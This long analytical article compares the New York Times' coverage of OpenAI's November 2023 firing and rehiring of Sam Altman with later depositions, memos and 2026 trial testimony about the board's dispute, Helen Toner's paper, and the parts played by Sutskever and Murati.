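# New York Times reporting on Sam Altman's November 2023 firing and return

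## The five days and how the Times explained them

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving. The board gave almost no public explanation. A team of New York Times reporters, chiefly Cade Metz, Mike Isaac, Tripp Mickle and Karen Weise, covered the events as they happened and then reconstructed them, mostly from anonymous sources. Documents and sworn testimony that became public in 2025 and 2026 make it possible to check much of their reporting.

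### A nonprofit in control of a business

Elon Musk, Altman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, with the stated aim of building AI that benefits all of humanity. The computing power cost far more than they had planned for, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Microsoft eventually committed $13 billion. The nonprofit's board remained in charge and could dismiss the chief executive, and the investors had no formal say in its decisions. The Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) called the company "a beast with two masters". In its announcement of the firing, which the technology newsletter Newcomer reproduced, OpenAI said that most of the directors were independent, that the independent directors held no equity, and that the board's first responsibility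 was to the mission.

In a Times article of 18 November, which the Deccan Herald reprinted, Metz wrongly wrote that Altman had turned OpenAI into a for-profit company in 2018. By December the paper had the date right and described a for-profit subsidiary. The error was small but awkward, since the firing was possible only because OpenAI as a whole had not become a for-profit company.

Six people sat on the board in November 2023, down from nine at the start of the year, and for months they had failed to agree on who should fill the empty seats. Altman, Sutskever, who was chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, who was president and chaired the board, worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur with a post at the RAND Corporation; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's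 Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove a director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting, so Sutskever and the three independent directors had enough votes to remove Altman from the board.

### From the vote to the deal

Mickle, Isaac, Weise and Metz published the fullest account of the five days on 9 December 2023. It also ran in the Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. On the afternoon of 16 November, the four directors held a 15-minute video call and voted, one at a time, to remove Altman. They kept the vote secret because they feared he would rally his network against them. About noon the next day Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race, joined what he expected to be a call with Sutskever and found the independent directors there too. He asked how he could help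 and promised to support an interim chief executive, but changed his mind within hours.

The board said little more in public than that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned the same day. That afternoon the directors held a call with about 15 OpenAI executives. They said that Altman had lied to them and that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. The executives told the directors to resign that night or lose the whole leadership team.

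On the morning of 18 November D'Angelo and McCauley called Altman and asked him to help steady the company. More than two dozen of his supporters spent that day at his house working to get him reinstated. Murati joined them and told the board that she could not continue as interim chief executive. Talks continued through 19 November and broke down over who the new directors should be, whether Altman should have a board seat, and whether a law firm should review his conduct. The board then appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming service Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Shortly before midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research lab.

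By the morning of 20 November more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. D'Angelo and Altman reached a deal late on 21 November. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director, and he accepted an independent investigation. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would leave the board, and D'Angelo would stay. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would join as chair, along with Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

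### What the Times published

The paper's account of the firing rests mainly on these pieces:

- 17 November 2023: the first news report, on the day of the firing. The board's statement was then nearly all the evidence there was. Eric Newcomer, the journalist behind Newcomer, observed the same day that nobody had yet given the full story in public.
- 18 November: *The Fear and Tension That Led to Sam Altman's Ouster at OpenAI*, by Metz. He drew on three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking, on half a dozen current and former employees, and on a message to staff that the Times had seen. He could not reach Altman, Sutskever or the independent directors.
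- 19 November: an explainer for general readers, which in a later version carried the names of Koblin, Granville and Karaian (2023), as *What Happened in the World of Artificial Intelligence*. It mostly summarised colleagues' reporting.
- 21 November: *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, by Metz, Mickle and Isaac. They had seen an email that Altman wrote, and otherwise relied on unnamed insiders, as Al-Sibai noted in *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, an article for the website Futurism. The programmer Simon Willison, linking to *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* on his blog, called it the first reporting he had seen with "a glimmer of an explanation".
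- 22 November: *Five days of chaos*, which ran abroad under the credit "International New York Times". What it has on the directors' motives comes from two or three unnamed people at a time.
- 9 December: the long reconstruction, based on interviews with more than 25 people. It also includes private text messages and on-the-record denials from Sutskever's lawyer and an OpenAI spokesperson.
- 7 March 2024: *Key OpenAI Executive Played a Pivotal Role in Sam Altman's Ouster*, by Isaac and colleagues, about Murati, and again from unnamed people.
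- March 2024: a report on the outcome of the inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI itself had announced on 8 March.

Two other Times writers had smaller parts. Erin Griffith shared the byline with Isaac, Metz and Mickle on an 18 November article about Altman's plans for a new AI company. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, wrote a piece that same day on what was and was not yet clear. He wrote another after Altman's return, which Portside republished as *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*. Roose had interviewed Altman for the podcast *Hard Fork* two days before the firing. His co-host, Casey Newton, recalled the interview in the Platformer article *OpenAI's alignment problem* and wrote that the board's action had stunned him.

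A reader cannot tell whether the "three people familiar with his thinking" learned of it from Sutskever himself or from others. The sources for his two reported motives also overlap, since two of the three people who told Metz about Sutskever's fears also said that he resented a diminished role at the company.

### Safety, honesty or a coup

People close to Sutskever described a conflict between safety and growth. According to the Deccan Herald text of Metz's article, Sutskever had grown more worried that OpenAI's technology could be dangerous and thought Altman was paying too little attention to the risk. This view is persuasive largely because of OpenAI's history. The founders had chosen a nonprofit because they did not want commercial incentives to drive the work, but ChatGPT turned the lab into a mass-market business in about a year. Two people familiar with the thinking of some directors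 told the December team that those directors saw this success as at odds with making safe AI. McCauley and Toner had ties to effective altruism and the rationalist movement, where many fear that AI could destroy humanity. If the danger was real and growth was displacing safety, then a board with a duty to humanity and none to shareholders was doing its job. Toner told the executives on 17 November that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

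The directors themselves spoke only about honesty in their public statement, and people familiar with their thinking gave the Times more detail. According to *Five days of chaos*, the directors had grown frustrated with Altman's behaviour over the previous year and wanted to control it. They were uneasy that he was raising money for his own ventures, including a drug development start-up, while raising money for OpenAI. Three people told the December team that the board also worried he was not sharing all of his plans for a chip project, which he had discussed with investors in the Middle East. Some directors came to believe that he was playing them off against one another, most visibly in a dispute over a research paper of Toner's. None of these concerns depends on a dangerous product or theft. A part-time board learns about a company largely from its chief executive, so directors who cannot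 believe him cannot supervise anything, including safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Altman remembered the conversations at issue very differently.

Altman's allies saw the firing as a coup, and one employee shouted the word during the call with the executives. Brockman, who chaired the board, objected both to the decision and to the others having met without him. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, O'Brien (2023) quoted him as saying that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened". The allies' best argument was that the board never named an offence. A message to staff on 18 November ruled out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety or security/privacy practice". When Nadella asked D'Angelo whether Altman had done anything nefarious, D'Angelo said no. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told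 the directors that they were breaching their fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in the organisation's interest: "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." Nine in ten employees, many of whom had joined OpenAI for its mission, said they might leave. In December the investor Ron Conway was still urging Altman by text message to get the talk about his firing stopped because it was "not true".

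Other outlets had further theories. Reuters reported that a research advance called Q* (pronounced "Q star") had alarmed some staff shortly before the firing. According to CJR, several sources then played down both the advance and its connection to Altman's removal.

### How the account moved

The explainer of 19 November shows how the Times weighed all this while the news was still coming in, because the website News Sniffer, which archives successive versions of articles, logged 17 changes to it. An early version, *What Just Happened in the World of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), put Sutskever's motives first. The Times reported that he was alarmed about the risks of the technology, thought Altman was not attending to them, and objected to his own diminished role. Further down, the article included two pieces of evidence that pointed away from this explanation. According to a company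 memo seen by the Times, Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined the board's ability to supervise OpenAI. Shear said in a statement that he had checked with the board and that it had not removed Altman over any particular disagreement on safety.

Later on 20 November the Times shortened the title to *What Happened in the World of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) and dropped the sentence about Sutskever's diminished role, but kept the memo and Shear's statement. Both were gone from the version by Koblin and colleagues that followed Altman's return, which said the board had been "tight-lipped" about its reasons and gave only the phrase about candour. This version added Toner's paper, which the Times had covered on 21 November, but put it near the end, in a passage about the industry's split between "doomers" and optimists. Another revision moved the paper into a short profile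 of Toner as a departing director. The Times still led with Sutskever's alarm as the explanation, and left it in place when it changed the page again a week later.

The one Times article written for people who had not followed the story left out the best document supporting the honesty explanation and the main evidence against the safety explanation. The cuts all favored the safety explanation, though editors do cut explainers for length, and by 22 November readers mostly wanted to know who was on the new board.

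The account in the news articles changed more than the one in the explainer. On 18 November Metz described Sutskever as leading the four directors. By 22 November the Times was reporting that Sutskever had "unexpectedly sided" with the other three, and in December that all four had been talking behind Altman's back for months. The emphasis also moved from a philosophical quarrel about AI to the board's loss of trust in its chief executive. Ezra Klein, a Times columnist and podcast host, went further than the reporters. In a conversation with Roose and Newton, which a blogger excerpted in New Savanna's *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business in an Era of Intelligent Machines* (2023), Klein said that people on both sides had told him safety was not behind the dispute. He said he had not believed them at first but eventually did. He also thought the board had acted on weak grounds. In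 the first days of December, the paper's explainer and one of its best-known columnists therefore gave different explanations.

Critics had a different complaint about the December reconstruction, that its facts did not support its conclusion. The article said near the top that the fight had shown that Silicon Valley's tech elite and wealthy corporate interests hold the upper hand in AI. Roose had been blunter in the column that Portside republished: "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost", with Leviathan standing for the view of AI as an alien power that people must restrain. Some of the Times's own reporting supports the critics. In the December article, D'Angelo proposed Summers and the old board encouraged the choice of Taylor, while Altman gave up his demand for a board seat and agreed to an investigation he had resisted. (Two weeks earlier, *Five days of chaos* had credited Altman's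 allies with offering the whole slate of new directors, and said that nobody had explained how Summers became involved.) Critics also found the December account of Altman's part inconsistent. Near the top of the article he declares war on the board within hours, but in the detailed account much further down he is toying with a new start-up until Conway and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, urge him to fight.

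The objection is fair about the terms of the deal but weaker about the larger outcome. Toner and Sutskever, two of the board's most cautious members, had left the board, and the threat that moved the directors had depended on Microsoft's money. CJR had already made both points at the end of November, when it said that Altman's return was not an all-out victory but that those who wanted to speed up AI research appeared to have won.

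### The Times in court, and the witnesses under oath

The Times also sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023, over the use of its articles to train AI models. In November 2026, the Authors Alliance reported in "The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation" that the litigation, now combined with suits by authors and other news publishers, was still pending. The November 2023 coverage and the December reconstruction appeared before the Times sued, and the March 2024 articles appeared after. A reader may reasonably look harder at the later articles, but the copyright dispute is not evidence that the paper's reporters got anything wrong, and some of what they published suited OpenAI's management.

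The testimony and exhibits in *Musk v. Altman* provide a better test of the Times's reporting. Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, sued the company and its leaders in a California state court in February 2024 and in federal court that August. He accused them of betraying the founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety. The case went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026. Several participants in the firing testified under oath and could be prosecuted for lying, a risk the Times's unnamed sources had not faced. On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired, so it did not decide whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

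## Helen Toner's research paper and the divided board

The sworn testimony matters most for the Times article of 21 November 2023, because *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* was the paper's first account of specific quarrels inside the board. Metz, Mickle and Isaac wrote that Altman and the directors had been at odds for more than a year, and that he had moved to push Toner out because he thought one of her research papers was critical of OpenAI. Nearly all their evidence came from unnamed people, apart from an email Altman had sent to colleagues.

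| What the Times reported on 21 November | What it cited |
|---|---|
| Altman complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety work and praise that of its rival Anthropic | Altman's email |
| He had reprimanded Toner and thought the paper dangerous to the company during a federal investigation | Altman's email |
| Senior OpenAI leaders, Sutskever among them, discussed whether to remove Toner | One person involved in the conversations |
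| The directors vetted four candidates for one empty seat and could not agree | Two people familiar with the board's deliberations |
| Anthropic's founders had tried to get the board to push Altman out before they left OpenAI | Three people familiar with the attempt; Anthropic denied it |
| Toner told executives that the destruction of OpenAI could be consistent with its mission | Three people who were on the call |

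The email is good evidence of what Altman thought of the paper and of the rebuke, but not that he tried to remove Toner. Other outlets repeated that claim, as in The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. The Times's only source for the talks about removing her was one unnamed person. Sutskever confirmed the talks almost two years later, in a deposition for *Musk v. Altman* on 1 October 2025. He said that he had talked with at least Altman about asking Toner to leave, and that he had supported the idea at one point.

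### The paper and Altman's complaint

In October 2023, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Toner worked, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she wrote for policymakers with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. *Decoding Intentions* starts from the problem that a government cannot learn much when a company or rival state promises to be careful with AI, since a careless one can promise the same thing. A government can learn more from a costly signal, which is a statement or action that will make the sender lose money, reputation or political standing if they fail to follow through.

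CSET's summary describes four ways of sending such a signal. A government or company can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the outset, for example by building facilities to test AI systems. It can take on installment costs, which fall due later, as when a developer agrees to ongoing verification of its systems. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender may recover them over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

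Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this to military AI, to governments' promotion of "democratic AI", and to companies' releases of large language models. They discussed OpenAI and Anthropic in the last of these three case studies, but the executive summary names neither company. Toner and her co-authors gave OpenAI some credit for the "system card" it published with GPT-4, a long account of the model's risks and the work done to reduce them. But they thought the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had drowned out that signal. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similarly capable. They counted this delay as an installment cost and wrote that it showed a willingness to avoid "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

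Altman's description was therefore accurate but incomplete. The comparison does favour Anthropic, and "frantic corner-cutting" is a harsh phrase for an OpenAI director to sign, even though it refers to the industry's reaction to ChatGPT's release. Toner's defence was also accurate. According to the Times, she told Altman it was an academic paper about how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of countries and companies developing AI, and most of the paper is about that.

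His claim that the paper was dangerous is harder to support. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI over the data it used to build its technology, and a passage about when two companies released their chatbots had little to do with that. Altman argued that the criticism mattered because of who had written it: "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." One person told Bloomberg that Altman feared regulators would take a director's criticism as a hint of deeper problems at the company, according to an article that also ran in The Star as *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023). The paper's own theory lends him some support. A director who criticises her own company risks her standing there, so outsiders have more reason to believe her than a rival who makes the same complaint.

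Sutskever, who voted to fire Altman weeks later, also objected. He testified that he found it a strange thing for Toner to have written and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He could not recall what the criticism was, only that the article praised Anthropic. Toner also seems to have told her fellow directors late. According to The Star's text, she emailed the rest of the board about the research and offered to answer questions after Altman had complained. Altman had fair grounds to complain about her courtesy and judgement, but much weaker grounds to remove her as a director.

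### What Altman told the other directors

The 9 December reconstruction added the part of the story that damaged Altman most. It reported that Toner offered to write an apology, but that Altman still told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to people with knowledge of the conversations. When the directors asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". OpenAI's spokesperson said Altman remembered this differently but did not give his version.

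The New Yorker and Bloomberg published much the same story that month. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarised Charles Duhigg's New Yorker account, in which a person familiar with the events said that Altman had set directors against one another to force Toner out. A person familiar with Altman's view told Duhigg that Altman admitted to having been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed but denied manipulating the board. Bloomberg's sources said that Altman had misrepresented directors' views to one another, and one said that he had quoted McCauley as saying that Toner obviously had to go. Like the Times, both publications relied on anonymous sources. These may have been the same few people, so the agreement among the three accounts is weaker support than it looks.

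McCauley's opinion mattered because removing Toner took four votes, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could supply at most three. The fourth had to come from D'Angelo or McCauley. If D'Angelo believed that McCauley had already made up her mind, he would have had less reason to resist.

McCauley has since confirmed her part under oath. In deposition extracts published by Heath (2026) in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, a lawyer asked her whether one of the incidents behind the firing was Altman's "misrepresentation" about her "allegedly saying Ms. Toner should obviously leave the board", and she answered yes. The question was leading, and McCauley can confirm only what she said, not what Altman told others in her absence. Her answer also doesn't rule out that he misread one of her remarks and passed it on in good faith. Altman replied in general terms at the trial. CBS News'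 *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that he disagreed with testimony portraying him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

The allegation is probably true in substance. McCauley's denial has been consistent since 2023, and Altman's side has conceded that he was trying to remove Toner. It is still unclear whether he lied, as Toner says, or was careless in describing other people's opinions.

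### Whether the paper caused the firing

In a May 2024 interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, Toner said the press had overplayed her research paper's role in Altman's firing. Many readers of the Times in November 2023 could have concluded that the board fired him over the paper, and the dates fit, since it appeared in October and the vote was on 16 November. Toner said it mattered more that Altman had lied to other directors after the paper came out to get her off the board. By then, in late October, the directors were already talking seriously about firing him, she said. Fortune (2024) reported the same interview but wrote that things "came to a head" after the paper, which makes it sound more decisive than she did. Fortune also quoted her as saying that after years of smooth explanations from Altman, "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

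Toner had an interest in denying any connection between Altman's attempt to remove her from the board and her part in firing him weeks later. But McCauley, whose seat was not in danger, also treated the episode as one complaint among several. She agreed in her deposition to six factors. One concerned Toner, another was the failure to add an AI safety expert to the board, and the other four concerned product releases and safety reviews. In parts of her testimony played to the jury in May 2026, she spoke of "buckets of concerns" that included resistance to oversight, lies, and worries raised by senior leaders (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner also told the jury, in video testimony, that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour.

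The paper itself at most prompted a quarrel, but Altman's handling of it contributed to the firing. That complaint may have counted for more than its place as one of six items suggests, because the directors could check it by asking McCauley. They had to take most of the others on trust from staff or piece them together afterwards. Without it, the board might have fired Altman later or fallen one short of the four votes, but nothing in the testimony suggests that the other complaints would have gone away.

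### The empty seats

The Times's reporting on the board vacancies was better supported, though incomplete. Three directors had left in 2023: Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman from Texas. Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported that the stalemate over replacements had hardened the divide between Altman and Brockman and the other directors.

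Toner explained in her deposition what they were arguing about. Some directors wanted another expert in AI safety, and according to Heath, the names considered were Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, all researchers in the field. Toner agreed with the lawyer that Altman had been "dragging his feet". She said he had contributed to a significant deadlock and generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups. That preference was not improper in itself, as OpenAI was by then a large business and its board had little experience of running one. But the directors thought Altman was delaying the appointment of people who would supervise him.

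An earlier episode in Toner's testimony makes the autumn quarrel look less like an isolated loss of temper. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should perhaps step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner said the directors had already agreed that a conflict became unacceptable only if a director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora was not doing. When she pointed this out, Brockman offered a different reason. She concluded that he and Altman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active director. If she is right, Toner was the second independent director Altman tried to move off the board that year.

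In the other episode, Toner testified, Altman suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign while still expecting him to return to the board. Altman dropped the plan after the independent directors objected. Toner took the suggestion as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence".

According to the December article, the old board had encouraged the choice of Bret Taylor as a new director, but McCauley testified that Altman had proposed Taylor months earlier and that she doubted Taylor could be impartial. She recalled that Taylor had mentioned his long connection with Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him. The extracts on all these disputes come from Toner and McCauley, who were on the same side.

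### The claim about Anthropic's founders

Metz, Mickle and Isaac also reported that a senior scientist and other researchers had earlier gone to the board to try to push Altman out. According to their report, the researchers left OpenAI when they failed, and the scientist formed Anthropic in 2021. Willison highlighted the passage on his blog as an interesting detail. Anthropic told the Times that its founders had negotiated their departure on agreed terms and that there had been no attempt to oust Altman when they left.

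Later evidence points to a different power struggle. In the memo on Altman's conduct that he compiled for the independent directors in autumn 2023, Sutskever wrote that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever complained that Altman would neither accept nor reject these conditions, but conceded in his deposition that he did not know precisely what they were. The passage describes an attempt to remove Brockman, not Altman, and does not mention an appeal to the board. The Times had three sources for its own claim, more than it had for most of the article, but the claim was flatly denied and no document or named witness supports it, so it remains unproven.

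Sutskever testified that, over the weekend after the firing, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. He remembered Toner as the most supportive director. In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner called this false. She wrote that she had not made the call happen and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. Both accept that there was a call. It lends some support to the suspicion that she favoured Anthropic, but it took place after the firing and cannot show why she voted to fire Altman.

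### Toner's remark about destroying the company

The Times reported Toner's most notorious remark in two forms. On 21 November, it paraphrased the remark as a reply to Kwon's charge that the directors were failing in their duty, and included her reasoning that the board's mission was to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity. It added that the board thought OpenAI would be stronger without Altman. In December, it quoted the remark as a one-line retort to Kwon. The later version is more vivid but makes it harder to see that she was making a point about a nonprofit's duties.

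Sutskever's testimony supports the substance of both. He recalled the executives saying that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He said Toner replied that it would be consistent, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that". He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at the time his own answer was "definitely" no.

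Toner came close to explaining herself in an interview that December. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident* that Toner said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her. The lawyer had argued that the directors would breach their duties if OpenAI fell apart, and she answered that the nonprofit's mission came first. OpenAI's 2018 charter supports this principle, since it commits the organisation to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. But no such project was ready to take over in November 2023. Toner's answer put the mission ahead of the company's survival but did not explain how the firing served the mission, which is what the executives had asked.

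## What Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did

The three independent directors needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever provided it. The Times described his role in four different ways between November 2023 and March 2024. It reported only in the last version that Murati, the executive the directors picked as interim chief, had also complained to them about Altman.

### Four descriptions of Sutskever

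According to Metz's article of 18 November, Sutskever led the other directors in firing Altman because he was alarmed about AI and resented his diminished role. Jakub Pachocki's recent promotion, reported in the Deccan Herald text, is a likely cause of the resentment. Pachocki, who had helped oversee GPT-4, had risen from a position below Sutskever to become director of research, alongside him.

Three days later Metz, Mickle and Isaac described Sutskever's vote as unexpected, since he had recently been discussing Toner's removal with other OpenAI leaders. The December reconstruction again described him as a long-standing opponent of Altman. The Star-Advertiser text says he felt slighted by Pachocki's promotion and believed that Altman was bad-mouthing the board to executives. Two people told the Times that he had warned several directors he might quit, which the directors took as an ultimatum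 to choose between him and Altman. On 7 March 2024 the Times reported that he was one of two executives who had brought complaints to directors in October 2023.

These versions conflict, because Sutskever could not have both led the removal after months of secret talks and joined it unexpectedly at the end. But his vote would have surprised anyone who had heard him discuss removing Toner, including the Times's source for those discussions. The November article therefore fairly describes how things looked to Altman's side, but is a poor guide to what Sutskever had been doing.

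### The article of 7 March 2024

Isaac and his colleagues published *Key OpenAI Executive Played a Pivotal Role in Sam Altman's Ouster* the day before OpenAI announced the outcome of the WilmerHale inquiry. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his Substack, thezvi, reproduced the central passages. According to the Times's unnamed sources, Murati approached some directors in October 2023 and described what some considered Altman's "playbook", in which he would first tell people what they wanted to hear, then try to undermine their credibility if they resisted him or took too long to decide. She also told the directors that she had sent Altman a private memo about his behaviour, and shared some of its details.

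Sutskever approached directors around the same time with similar complaints. Some directors feared that both executives would leave if Altman's behaviour did not change, and that other talented staff would follow. The article also mentioned their concern about the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund Altman had set up.

Murati's denial was narrower than the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024) suggests. In her note to staff, she denied only that she had contacted the board to give feedback about Altman, that she was responsible for his firing, and that she had supported it. She confirmed that directors had contacted her and that she had answered them with "all feedback Sam already knew". She did not dispute the private memo or the description of Altman's methods.

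In December, Sutskever's lawyer called the claim that Sutskever had threatened to quit "categorically false," and in March he used the same words to deny that Sutskever had approached the board. Neither denial addressed what Sutskever thought of Altman or what he told directors once they were talking.

Murati also attacked the paper's sources, accusing the previous board in a public post of trying to "scapegoat" her with anonymous claims. Mowshowitz likewise thought the article looked like an advance leak from at least one former director. He found it conspicuous that the article left out AI safety, Toner, and Altman's attempt to change the board. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Mowshowitz quoted at length, called it "a loser's spoiler move" by people who knew the inquiry was about to clear Altman.

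The suspicion is reasonable, because the former directors gained from any evidence that senior executives had shared their complaints, and few other people knew what Murati had told them. But a self-interested source can be accurate. Mowshowitz made a better objection to the article's logic. He argued that a board afraid of losing Murati and Sutskever would hardly have risked the larger exodus that Altman's removal could cause. He concluded that this fear could explain the timing of the firing but was too weak to be the main reason for it.

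### Who went to whom

Toner told the jury in May 2026 that the firing began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal had described the approach a year earlier in an excerpt from her book *The Optimist*. The blogger lennxa quoted the passage in *The Real Story Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*. Hagey wrote that Sutskever emailed Toner in late September 2023 to ask whether she had time to talk, although they rarely spoke outside board meetings. On the phone he hesitated, then hinted, "You should talk to Mira more."

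In his October 2025 deposition, posted online by a reader as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because removal was not feasible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman. In his view, it became feasible when several of them left the board in quick succession.

Some news reports of his trial testimony were unclear on this point. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he collected evidence for about a year, while a CNN report carried in Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) said months. The deposition suggests that he spent a year thinking about removing Altman. He assembled the evidence later, after the independent directors asked him for it.

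This largely contradicts the lawyer's denial in March 2024. He may have meant that the directors had requested the memo, which is true. But they requested it after Sutskever had already told them his opinion of Altman, and Toner testified that Sutskever had started those conversations.

Murati's denial has held up better. Sutskever's hint to Toner suggests that a director then contacted Murati, as she had told her staff, but her published testimony does not settle who made the first contact. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that she later told the New Yorker she had shared what she was seeing with the board, but that fits either version.

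### The memo and its main source

Sutskever thought it was most likely D'Angelo who asked him for the memo and whether he had screenshots. On the memo's first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He told the lawyers he thought the appropriate action was "termination". He sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He said he kept it from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions with the directors "disappear".

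The memo included these complaints:

- Altman had lied to Murati about Jason Kwon's opinion on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before the internal board that reviewed models for safety.
- He had undermined Murati and Sutskever and pitted Pachocki against Sutskever. Asked what the lie was, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.
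- He had retaliated subtly after Murati gave him critical feedback.
- Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour.

Murati was the source for much of this. Sutskever testified that "most or all" of the screenshots came from her, including, he thought, one of texts between Altman and Brockman. She also told him the Y Combinator story, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not check the story with Lightcap or ask Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and he did not know whether that model had gone through the safety review. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said. In the memo he had suggested that the directors speak to several other employees, but he did not know whether they did.

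The Times reported in March 2024 that Sutskever and Murati had raised similar concerns at about the same time. Their accounts were not fully independent, because Sutskever's evidence came largely from Murati. He also had some direct experience, as in the dispute over Pachocki. He said that he had since learned no facts that changed his view, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

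The memo also weakens Murati's claim to have kept her distance. Sutskever, a director, testified at the trial that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", Reuters reported. She may not have known what he would do with the screenshots. He thought he had probably shown her the finished memo, but did not definitely remember doing so.

The document is 52 pages long according to the deposition, but IBTimes UK, summarising the New Yorker, reported roughly 70 pages of memos about Altman and Brockman. The larger figure probably includes a separate memo Sutskever wrote criticising Brockman. In October 2025 a magistrate judge ordered Sutskever to hand over that second memo. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) described it as written by Brockman, but Sutskever had testified that he drafted it.

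### Murati under oath

Murati's video testimony, which the jury saw on 6 May 2026, supported the substance of what the Times had published about her two years before. She said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that she also said he pitted executives against one another and undermined her. An earlier Reuters version by Bensinger and Babu (2026) says she affirmed those claims "under questioning", so the wording may have been a lawyer's. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip safety review, and that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth.

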